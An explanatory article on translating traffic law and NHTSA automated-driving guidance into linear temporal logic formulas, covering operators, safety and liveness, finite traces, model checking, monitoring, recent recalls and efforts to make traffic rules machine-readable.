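# Writing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Requirements in Linear Temporal Logic from NHTSA Guidance and Traffic Law

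## What does it mean to write a driving rule in temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how conditions may and may not change over time. Engineers who work on automated vehicles use it to write driving rules in a form that a computer can check. The rules start out as ordinary prose, in traffic codes and in guidance from regulators such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and someone has to translate them. Take the rule "do not cross the stop line while the light is red". Real traffic codes attach exceptions to it, but the bare version is enough to show how the notation works. In LTL it becomes

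G(red → ¬cross)

which reads: at every moment, if the light is red, then the vehicle is not crossing the stop line.

*Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists three components of an LTL formula: basic statements (red, cross), Boolean operators that combine them (→, ¬), and temporal operators that specify when they hold (G).

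### Propositions and traces

The basic statements are called atomic propositions, and each is true or false at any moment. In the red-light formula, *red* is true when the signal facing the ego vehicle (the vehicle the rule governs) shows red, and *cross* is true when the front of that vehicle passes over the stop line. LTL does not specify how a computer detects that the light is red. That requires a camera, a map or a simulator, plus a separate definition for each proposition.

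A trace records which atomic propositions hold at each step of a drive. Formally, it is a sequence π = π₀ π₁ π₂ …, where πᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step i. If π₃ = {red}, then at step 3 the light is red and the vehicle is not crossing, because *cross* is not in the set. This kind of trace records the order of the steps but not the time between them, so step 3 could come a tenth of a second or a minute after step 2.

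### The operators

The truth of a formula depends on the trace and on the step at which one evaluates it. An atomic proposition p is true at step i if p belongs to πᵢ. Larger formulas get their truth value from their parts:

| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | φ and ψ are both true at step i |
| φ → ψ | φ implies ψ | φ is false at step i, or ψ is true at step i |
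| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ is true at step i, or G φ is true at step i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Many papers write ○, □ and ◇ for X, G and F. Some of these operators can be defined from others. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from negation, conjunction, next and until, and defines the rest as abbreviations. F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

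An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so red → ¬cross holds at any step where the light is not red. This is the intended behavior, since the rule forbids nothing on green. Without the G in front, the formula would apply only to step 0, the first instant of the drive, and a car could run every later red light without violating the formula.

The until operator (U) is easy to misuse because it also requires the awaited event to happen. Suppose an engineer writes "stay behind the line until the light is green" as ¬cross U green. If the signal stays red forever, this formula is false, even though the car waited as it should. Weak until (W) drops this requirement, so a car that waits forever satisfies ¬cross W green. Mehdipour and colleagues give a formula with the same problem, G(por → (sd U pos)), which requires the ego vehicle to slow down (sd) whenever a pedestrian is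 on the road (por), until that pedestrian is on the sidewalk (pos). Taken literally, it is false of any drive in which the pedestrian steps onto the road and never reaches the sidewalk, however the car behaves.

The formula ¬cross W green cannot replace the original rule, G(red → ¬cross), which forbids crossing during every red phase. With the weak until (W), the formula forbids crossing only until the light is first green, so it allows the vehicle to cross when the light turns red again.

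### The red-light rule on two traces

In this lawful trace the vehicle waits through three red steps and crosses after the light has changed.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | true | true | true | false | false |
| cross | false | false | false | false | true |
| ¬cross | true | true | true | true | false |
| red → ¬cross | true | true | true | true | true |

At steps 0, 1 and 2 the light is red and the vehicle is not crossing, so both sides of the implication are true. At steps 3 and 4 the light is no longer red, so the implication holds whatever the vehicle does, even at step 4, where the vehicle crosses and ¬cross is false. The bottom row is therefore true at every step, so G(red → ¬cross) is true at step 0 and the trace satisfies the rule.

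In the unlawful trace the light turns red at step 1 and the vehicle crosses at step 2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | false | true | true | true | false |
| cross | false | false | true | false | false |
| ¬cross | true | true | false | true | true |
| red → ¬cross | true | true | false | true | true |

Here the implication fails at step 2 because its left-hand side is true and its right-hand side is false. A single failure makes the G formula false for the whole trace.

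Whether a car violates a rule depends heavily on what the propositions mean. Qi and colleagues write a similar rule for a left turn as □(¬g → ¬i), where g stands for a green light and i for the intersection area. They intend it to make the vehicle wait for green before entering. Because amber is not green, their formula also forbids entering on amber, which G(red → ¬cross) allows. Also, i describes being in the intersection, while *cross* describes the moment of passing the line. On a literal reading, a car that enters on green and is still inside when the light changes would violate □(¬g → ¬i) but not G(red → ¬cross).

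### Safety and liveness

The red-light rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, because it forbids something. Requirements that something must happen are called liveness properties, and checking them is quite different from checking safety properties.

A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, require the bad thing to be irremediable, meaning that no continuation of the trace can put it right. The part of the trace up to that point is a bad prefix. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, defines this formally. Let L be the set of infinite traces that have the property. L is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside L, there is a number k such that the first k steps of σ, followed by any continuation ρ, give a trace outside L. In the unlawful trace above, steps 0 to 2 form a bad prefix, so the formula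 stays false however the car drives afterwards.

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies the property. One example is Qi and colleagues' requirement that the ego vehicle eventually reach its target area, written F target. No finite recording can prove a violation, because the car might still arrive after the recording ends.

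In logic, "safety" has little to do with road safety. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification, although changing lanes is acceptable in many situations. A car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies the red-light formula, which is one reason to combine both kinds of specification, as Qi and colleagues do. Their left-turn specification combines F target with the traffic-light rule and a ban on collisions and on entering non-drivable areas.

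Some formulas combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and until is one of their examples. At the stop line, ¬cross U green splits into ¬cross W green, which is a requirement on the vehicle, and F green, which depends only on the signal. An engineer who wants to judge only the vehicle should keep ¬cross W green and drop F green.

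### Drives that end

Standard LTL describes infinite traces. This suits an operating system, which is expected to keep running, but a drive and its recording both end. Alpern and Schneider handled terminating executions by repeating the final state forever. The alternative is LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but describes finite traces. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined what changes when traces are finite.

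Most of the definitions need only a small change. G φ now means that φ holds at every step up to and including the last, and F φ means that φ holds at some step no later than the last. The evaluations of the two five-step traces above already used LTLf.

The next operator, X, needs more care because the last step has no successor. De Giacomo and Vardi make X φ false there. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, calls this the strong next and also defines a weak next, which is true at the end of a trace. Suppose a requirement says that a car which reaches a stop sign must be stationary at the next step, and the log ends just as the car reaches the sign. The drive violates the requirement under strong next but not under weak next.

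Some combinations of operators also lose their usual meaning over finite traces. Over an infinite trace, G F rightlane means that the vehicle repeatedly returns to the right-hand lane. Over a finite one, it is true exactly when the vehicle is in the right-hand lane at the last step, because "eventually" can refer only to that step once the trace reaches it. De Giacomo and Vardi show that F G rightlane reduces to the same condition. Conditional formulas such as G(stopped → F proceed), "whenever the vehicle has stopped, it later proceeds", still make sense.

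LTLf gives a definite answer about a drive when the recording ends. If the car never reached its target, F target is false. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is no longer quite the right word for such a formula, because a finite run can refute it. But the answer depends on where the recording stops. If a log ends while a car is waiting properly at a junction, G(stopped → F proceed) is false.

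Neither LTL nor LTLf can express how many seconds or metres a rule allows. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators. In Mehdipour and colleagues' example, sd U[0,5] stop requires the vehicle to slow down and stop completely within 5 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) also compares measured quantities with thresholds. For example, G[0,T](v(t) < vmax) requires the speed v to stay below the limit vmax throughout a scenario of duration T.

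### Model checking and monitoring

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic to program verification. It adapted a fragment of logicians' existing "tense logic" with just two temporal operators, F and G. Pnueli wanted to reason about programs that run without halting, such as an operating system that must eventually grant every request, which is G(request → F grant) in the present notation. The framework was meant to be general, and the paper mentions programs that drive robots among its possible subjects, provided the system moves in discrete steps. The paper set aside whether a response takes milliseconds or seconds. Pnueli also proved that, for a system with finitely many states, a mechanical procedure can decide whether one condition always eventually leads to another.

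Model checking is an exhaustive search of this kind. *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), a textbook by Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen, describes it as an automated technique that takes a finite-state model of a system and a formal property, and systematically checks whether the model has the property. The tool searches for a trace that satisfies the negation of the formula, which for the red-light rule is F(red ∧ cross). Any such trace is a counterexample, a specific sequence of steps that breaks the rule. Suppose the model contains a car that needs two steps to stop and a light that may turn red at any time. The counterexample might have the car one step from the line on green at step 0, the light turning red at step 1 with the car already braking, and the car crossing the line at step 2. According to *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran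 and Wang, 2025), the tool NuSMV returns the shortest counterexample it can find. A finite path is not enough to violate a liveness property. Teaching slides from the Institute for Applied Information Processing and Communications (2023) describe the counterexample in this case as an infinite, lasso-shaped trace, such as a car that enters a roundabout and circles it forever. If the search finds no counterexample, the formula holds for the model, but whether it holds for the actual car depends on how accurately the model represents the car and its surroundings.

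Monitoring needs no model of the world. A monitor reads a single trace and reports whether it violates the formula, either during the drive (online) or afterwards from a recording (offline). Because an online monitor has seen only part of the trace, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) uses three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. On the unlawful trace, a monitor for G(red → ¬cross) reports "inconclusive" at steps 0 and 1 and "false" from step 2 on. On the lawful trace it reports "inconclusive" at every step, since the car could still run a later red light. A monitor for F target reports "inconclusive" until the car arrives and "true" from then on. A monitor for G(stopped → F proceed) reports "inconclusive" throughout the drive, because a stopped car might still proceed and a moving car might later stop and never proceed.

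### Why do this for driving?

One reason to write a driving rule in temporal logic is that a formula has a single meaning once its propositions are fixed, while an English sentence may have several. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) gives "if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection" as an example of a rule for LTL. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether the rule requires the car to stop, as it literally says, or only forbids crossing the stop line while the light is red, which is G(red → ¬cross). A driver who sees the red light from far off, rolls slowly towards it and reaches the line just after it turns green has broken the first version but obeyed the second.

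Experience outside driving suggests that formalising requirements catches real mistakes. Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalised the requirements for part of an ISDN telephone protocol, they found that 55% of the original informal requirements were inconsistent. Many people have drafted and amended traffic rules, so there is no obvious reason to expect those rules to be more consistent, but the ISDN figure comes from a single case and cannot be applied directly to traffic law.

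The more practical benefit of temporal logic is automatic checking. A program can check every tenth of a second of a test fleet's recordings against every rule, which no person could do, and it applies the same formula to every drive. Manas and colleagues cite formalisations of German highway rules that allow automatic testing of whether a trajectory satisfies all the encoded rules.

They also stress that an automated vehicle's decisions need legally defensible explanations, above all after an accident, when someone has to justify why the car overtook or failed to yield. A formula helps provide such an explanation if its author records which provision of the traffic code it came from. An investigator can then trace a violation from the step at which the formula became false to the proposition responsible, and then to the sentence of law. When a legislature amends the provision, engineers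 can also use the record to find which formulas to revisit.

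## What does NHTSA require of an automated vehicle's behaviour?

NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, has not yet adopted a binding standard for how an automated driving system (ADS) must behave in traffic, although it started work on one in March 2026. An ADS is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human, at least under some conditions. NHTSA has published guidance on how an ADS should drive, and it can force a recall when a vehicle drives dangerously. Most of the driving rules on US roads come from the states.

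### Federal and state powers

NHTSA regulates vehicles and their equipment, and the states regulate most aspects of driving them. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), NHTSA's main guidance document on automated driving, lists the duties of each. NHTSA sets and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and manages recalls of defective vehicles nationwide. States license drivers, register vehicles, regulate insurance, and enact and enforce traffic law. Manufacturers certify that each new car model meets every applicable FMVSS and can sell it without prior federal approval. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards.

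This division assumes that a human driver, whom a state can license and fine, operates a vehicle that NHTSA can test. An ADS is both driver and equipment. If it runs a red light, it breaks state traffic law, and a product under NHTSA's jurisdiction has also performed badly. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, kept the division in its September 2026 national strategy. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), the department added that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect.

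The red-light formula G(red → ¬cross) is therefore based on a state vehicle code, and an engineer whose cars operate in several states has to check it against each state's code. For this reason, the Federal Highway Administration, another part of the department, is working on machine-readable versions of traffic rules.

### The 2017 guidance

*Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016, which NHTSA had issued as guidance, without a rulemaking, to get a first framework out quickly. The 2017 document is also guidance, and NHTSA calls it "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". A company may publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment explaining how it dealt with the recommendations, but NHTSA cannot require one and does not approve those that companies publish. The agency also urged states not to write the guidance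 into their own statutes.

The recommendations come under 12 headings, which NHTSA calls safety elements. Only four of them describe what the vehicle does on the road.

| Kind | Safety elements | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | Object and event detection and response; fallback (minimal risk condition); federal, state and local laws; post-crash ADS behaviour | The ADS detects and responds to pedestrians, animals and other vehicles |
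| Conditions for that behaviour | Operational design domain | The developer documents road types, speed range and weather |
| Information and records | Human machine interface; data recording | The vehicle records whether the ADS or a human was in control before a crash |
| Vehicle structure | Crashworthiness | Occupant protection works whoever is driving |
| Company process | System safety; validation methods; vehicle cybersecurity; consumer education and training | The company documents design changes and tests so that others can trace them |

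Even the behavioural elements contain few direct statements about driving. In most of them, NHTSA encourages a company to have a documented process for assessing, testing and validating some ability. A company could follow that recommendation and still build a car that drives badly. An engineer writing formulas therefore has to pick out the sentences whose subject is the vehicle. For example, NHTSA writes that a vehicle outside its operational design domain should move to a minimal risk condition. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. A minimal risk condition is a state such as a safe stop, preferably out of the traffic lane.

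The ODD is useful for formalisation because it can be the condition in an implication. In G(odd → φ), the requirement φ applies only while the vehicle is within its ODD. But the developer writes the ODD, so two automated vehicles on the same street may be subject to different formulas.

The recommendations on the human machine interface are easier to translate into LTL than those on driving. At a minimum, an ADS should be able to tell the operator or occupant that it is working properly, engaged, unavailable, malfunctioning, or asking a human to take over. The formula G(malfunction → warning) expresses the malfunction case. Both of its propositions concern the vehicle's own software, which can log them directly. The formula would not catch a malfunction that the software did not detect.

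### Behavioural competencies

NHTSA uses the term behavioural competency for an ability that an ADS needs in the traffic it will regularly meet. The examples in the 2017 guidance are lane keeping, compliance with traffic law, reasonable road etiquette, and suitable reactions to hazards and other vehicles. NHTSA refers developers to a longer list from California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The list, which NHTSA had printed in the 2016 policy, has 28 entries, including following another car in stop-and-go traffic, responding to stop signs, navigating roundabouts and yielding to emergency vehicles. NHTSA describes the PATH set as a minimum, because the full set depends on the particular ADS, its ODD and its fallback strategy.

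Each entry names a skill, but a formula also needs a trigger (the condition under which the duty applies) and a threshold that separates compliance from violation. It needs a legal source too if anyone is to rely on it in a dispute.

A first attempt at formalising the response to emergency vehicles might be G(emergency → F yield), meaning that whenever there is an emergency vehicle, the ego vehicle eventually yields. The competency does not specify whether *emergency* covers a parked ambulance, or one travelling the other way on a divided road. It also does not define yielding or set a time for it. State law fills some of these gaps. Section 21806 of the California Vehicle Code makes the duty depend on a siren and a visible red light, and requires surrounding traffic to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until the emergency vehicle has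 passed. This is much closer to a formula, although the section also uses the phrase "immediate approach" without giving a distance.

Writing lane keeping as G inlane would forbid every lane change. It would also forbid crossing a double line to pass a broken-down vehicle, which NHTSA expects an ADS to handle. It is also unclear when a vehicle counts as having left its lane, since a tyre may touch the marking for a fraction of a second. Traffic law does not help much here, because many state codes follow a model wording that requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practicable".

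The fallback requirement, G(¬odd → F mrc), states that whenever the vehicle is outside its ODD, it eventually reaches a minimal risk condition. The developer's documentation can define when the vehicle is outside its ODD, at least for items such as road type and speed. But the formula sets no deadline, so a car that leaves its ODD and drives on for an hour has not yet violated it. NHTSA also does not specify what counts as *mrc*, because the right condition varies with the type and extent of the failure. Traffic law has no provision that fills these gaps, since legislatures wrote it for human drivers, who have no ODD.

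Road etiquette may be impossible to formalise in this sense, because a custom with a legal source and a threshold would be a traffic rule.

In 2018 NHTSA published *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, which brings competencies closer to being testable. It builds a test case from a manoeuvre, a set of ODD conditions, the objects and events the ADS must respond to, and the system's behaviour when something fails. For example, a tester might have the vehicle change lanes on a dry motorway at a given speed while another car moves into the same gap. This defines what triggers the vehicle's response, but the tester still has to choose what to measure and which result counts as a pass.

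### From guidance towards a standard

In November 2020 NHTSA considered turning expectations about driving into law and decided that it was too early. It published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for comments before proposing a rule. NHTSA (2020) explained that a standard needs an objective metric (what to measure) and a minimum level of performance on it. A standard based on too little research might constrain the wrong aspect of performance, miss the ones that matter, and give people an unreliable sense of security. Temporal logic formulas carry the same risk. For example, checking G(v < vmax), which requires the car's speed to stay below a limit at all times, doesn't show whether the car detected a pedestrian.

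The 2020 notice divided the work of an ADS into sensing, perception, planning and control. Formulas about driving mostly constrain planning and control, while their atomic propositions, such as *red*, depend on sensing and perception. NHTSA also distinguished process measures, such as methods for analysing risk during design, from engineering measures, by which it meant metrics, thresholds and test procedures, and only the engineering measures can supply what the competency lists lack.

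The next major change came on 24 April 2025, when the department and NHTSA announced a new AV Framework. Its stated principles are the safety of current operations, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the first fifteen months of activity, much of which concerned equipment. For instance, NHTSA proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on windscreen wipers and gear displays, and to let manufacturers put the tyre placard on the left side of a vehicle that has no driver's side. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed further equipment specifications, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. None of these proposals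 specifies how the ADS must drive.

Exemptions come closer to regulating behaviour. A company needs an exemption to sell or commercially operate a vehicle that fails some FMVSS, for example because it has no brake pedal, and NHTSA may attach conditions. Since June 2025 the agency has put the detailed conditions in a separate "operational authorization", which it tailors to the company and the current capabilities of its ADS, and can revise later. NHTSA gives the example of a small, low-speed deployment in one area that expands over time. Such limits are easy to write in LTL, since G(engaged → (inarea ∧ slow)) needs only a map boundary and a speed. But they bind only the exempted vehicles, and the formula has to change whenever NHTSA revises the authorization.

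NHTSA began work on a general standard on 10 March 2026, when it announced a rulemaking on ADS performance requirements that it expects to produce one or more new FMVSS. The federal regulatory agenda lists a project called "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA plans to identify behavioural competencies, assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests, and find metrics for each competency that predict and track safety outcomes. According to the agenda entry, the project is meant to address the patchwork of state laws that ADS developers now face.

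NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described the same plan in an interview carried by Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029. The US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026).

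The agenda gave October 2026 as the date for an advance notice, which has no legal deadline, and Fischer said in early September that the notice was still in development. An advance notice would contain questions, not requirements. Manufacturers would not have to comply with anything until NHTSA had issued a proposed rule and then a final rule. In the meantime, NHTSA is replacing its 2017 guidance with new guidance, which will also be voluntary. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces draft chapters on individual topics, with a year for public comment. Fischer expects the chapters to cover remote operation, software updates and encounters with emergency responders.

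### The UN regulation

International regulators moved faster. On 24 June 2026, the UN body that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted a global technical regulation on ADS. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. NHTSA calls it the first unified global framework for vehicles at SAE levels 4 and 5, where no human has to be ready to take over.

The vote did not make the regulation US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a country that finds it cannot do so tells the UN body why. In the United States, that process would have to produce an FMVSS or some other domestic rule.

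According to NHTSA's summary, the draft set general requirements for how an ADS performs the driving task and interacts with users. The other parts covered the manufacturer's safety management system, testing environment, monitoring of vehicles after deployment, and safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. An engineer would find most of the material for formulas in the section on the driving task.

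US carmakers thought such a text would be hard to fit into American law. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA that US standards must use objective, measurable terms so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether their vehicles comply. In Europe, an approval authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and its experts can judge whether a safety case is convincing. Under US self-certification, nobody outside the company makes that judgement before sale, so the standard has to be clear enough for the company to apply alone.

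### The "objective terms" test

The carmakers base their argument on a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 30111, which requires every FMVSS to meet the need for motor vehicle safety, to be practicable, and to be "stated in objective terms". NHTSA has confirmed that ADS performance requirements will have to meet these criteria, and that the test procedures must be objective too. Morrison gave the practical reason in the Claims Journal interview, saying that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

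FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, is an example of an objective requirement. In one of its tests, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. Unlike "respond to hazards", the standard specifies a metric, a threshold and test conditions, so two laboratories that follow it should reach the same verdict.

A federal appeals court explained the word "objective" in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case about a crash protection standard. Compliance tests must give identical results under identical conditions, and whether a vehicle passes must be decided by instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. The court accepted much of the standard but sent part of it back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The standard set numerical limits on the forces, but the dummy used to measure them could vary from one laboratory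 to another.

Temporal logic meets part of this demand, since a formula with fixed propositions has only one meaning. But the dummy problem can recur in how the propositions are defined. If one laboratory counts a car as "stopped" below 0.5 km/h and another below 2 km/h, they can use the same formula and disagree about the same drive. A standard based on formulas would therefore have to define each proposition as carefully as the formula, including the sensor or map that supplies it.

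The statute also affects which formulas are suitable. No finite test can refute a bare "eventually", so F mrc would need a deadline before a manufacturer could fail it. Standards must also be practicable, which roughly means that manufacturers can meet them with available technology at a reasonable cost. This rules out requirements whose truth depends on other people, such as the earlier pedestrian formula, G(por → (sd U pos)).

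Repeatability is harder to achieve because city traffic cannot be reproduced as closely as a laboratory braking test, and writing requirements in logic does little to help. The 2018 test cases suggest staging the same encounter many times on a track or in simulation. The result applies only to the staged encounter, so a regulator has to decide how many encounters, and of what kind, are enough.

### What recalls show about unsafe driving

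While the standard is in preparation, NHTSA regulates driving behaviour mainly through its power over defects. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the agency has already used its investigation and recall powers on vehicles with automated features. The legal test is whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no FMVSS covers the behaviour. NHTSA needs no metric or threshold in advance, so it can act on conduct that nobody foresaw, but a manufacturer may learn only afterwards that the agency considers a behaviour an unreasonable risk.

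Tesla's rolling-stop recall of early 2022 is unusually close to a formal specification. It covered about 54,000 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise and that is therefore not an ADS. The software let a car pass an all-way stop without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's recall report, it did so only if the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla's engineers had written down a trigger and thresholds, but for behaviour that state law forbids. A formula for the lawful version is

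G(arrive → (¬cross W stopped))

where *arrive* marks the moment when the car comes within some fixed distance of the stop sign, and *stopped* means stationary at the line. Without that last detail, a car that halts in a queue twenty metres back and then rolls past the sign would satisfy the formula. The recall followed meetings between NHTSA and Tesla, and Tesla removed the feature with a software update. Tesla had limited it to quiet junctions, and that was not enough to save it.

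In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla vehicles using Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. The reports described cars entering junctions on red or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In some complaints, the car stopped at the red light, then set off before the light changed. Such a car obeys the rule "stop at a red light" but violates G(red → ¬cross).

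The same distinction came up with school buses. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its robotaxis in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo filed a software recall that December. The Atlanta drive would have satisfied G(flashing → F stopped), which requires the vehicle to stop eventually, but violated G(flashing → ¬pass), which has the same form as the red-light rule. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo vehicles had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

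Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service in 2026, after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had already listed temporary work zones among the things an ADS should be able to handle. A formula limiting speed in work zones would have caught these drives only if *workzone* was true while the cars were in them. If a monitor takes that proposition from the same software that failed to recognise the cones, the left-hand side of the implication is false, so the implication holds and the car passes.

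NHTSA learns of many problems from crash reports. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a driver-assistance system like Tesla's. An amended version of the order took effect in June 2025, and by the end of that year NHTSA had received reports under it of 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 alleged driver-assistance crashes. Follow-up with the companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The counts do not show which kind of system is safer, because they do not include the distance driven. They also omit cases where a car runs a red light without crashing, since the order covers only crashes. A monitor that checked each company's driving logs against G(red → ¬cross) would find such cases, but only the companies hold the logs.

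In July 2026 NHTSA told developers to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency response (quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Driverless vehicles had entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) reported that the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the government's view that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

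"Do not enter an emergency scene" and "do not block an ambulance" are both safety properties, and an engineer could quickly write either as a G formula. Defining the propositions would take much longer. If a fire crew has not yet put out cones, only the firefighters may know where the scene begins, and a car that stops to avoid entering it may block an ambulance.

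## Where are the rules of the road written down, and can a machine read them?

The driving rules for a single American street come from at least three places: the state's vehicle code, local ordinances, and the signs and markings on the street itself. All three are meant for human drivers. Several projects in the US and Britain have tried to put such rules into a form that software can use, with results ranging from a searchable archive of legal text to sentences that look almost like formulas.

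### State codes, ordinances, signs and handbooks

Each state legislature enacts its own vehicle code. Connecticut passed the first statewide traffic rules in 1901, according to *Detailed Analysis of ADS-Deployment Readiness of the Existing Traffic Laws and Regulations* (Ma, Garrett and Morgan, 2020), a survey for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The codes resemble one another because many legislatures borrowed from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model code from 1926 that has no legal force and was last updated in 2000. Developers can use its chapter headings to find rules in a state code, but they have to take the wording from the state code itself.

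That wording differs even for simple rules, such as the one for overtaking a cyclist. Section 21760 of the California Vehicle Code forbids drivers to pass with less than three feet between any part of the vehicle and any part of the bicycle or its rider. Section 3303 of Pennsylvania's vehicle code requires at least four feet, and also "a careful and prudent reduced speed". The main sentence of each section gives a different formula:

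- California: G(passing → gap3)
- Pennsylvania: G(passing → (gap4 ∧ slowed))

A car that passes at three and a half feet satisfies the first and violates the second. The Pennsylvania formula is also harder to check, because the section gives no number for the speed.

Cities and counties can add to state law or depart from it where the state allows. In New York State, a driver may turn right on red unless a sign forbids it, while in New York City a driver may do so only where a sign permits it. The formula G(red → ¬cross) is too strict for both places. Leaving aside the duties to stop and give way first, the two rules are:

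- New York State: G((red ∧ cross) → (right ∧ ¬noturnsign))
- New York City: G((red ∧ cross) → (right ∧ turnsign))

If the car's camera misses a sign, the state formula approves a forbidden turn, whereas the city formula rejects a lawful one.

Ma and colleagues considered local rules the greatest obstacle to a complete database of traffic law, because nobody had collected them. Local additions can also be hard to spot. For example, Overland Park, Kansas, includes a flashing yellow arrow among its traffic signals, but the state code does not.

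Signs, signals and road markings have legal force because state codes require drivers to obey them. FHWA publishes their standard designs in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, but no national database records where they are. A car that read every sign correctly would still miss some rules. *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024) gives the examples of default speed limits on certain classes of road and the duty to move over for emergency workers.

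Driver handbooks are easier to read than statutes, and they often supply the numbers that statutes lack. The Uniform Vehicle Code forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Ma and colleagues found that New York's handbook recommends a gap of two seconds, California's three, and Florida's and Pennsylvania's four. An engineer could easily turn "three seconds" into a formula, but the handbook is not the law. California's statute uses the "reasonable and prudent" wording, so a car that follows at two and a half seconds falls short of the handbook's recommendation without necessarily breaking the law. On an icy road, a car that follows at three seconds may still be too close.

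### The federal database

FHWA began work on a traffic-rule database for automated driving systems in 2019. FHWA's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (2023) describes the prototype, which holds sample rules from the Uniform Vehicle Code and a few jurisdictions. Each rule consists of linked records:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The state, county or city, with its boundary |
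| Title | The body of law, with a reference and a web link |
| Instruction | The text of one self-contained provision |
| Situation | A label such as "stop at intersection with a red signal" |
| Traffic control type | The kind of sign, signal or marking involved |

A vehicle sends the database its latitude and longitude and receives the identifiers of the jurisdictions that contain that point. It can then use an identifier to request the jurisdiction's boundary, which lets it detect when it is about to leave, and a list of the driving situations for which rules exist there. The records are stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that keeps every past version, so that a vehicle can verify that a text is authentic.

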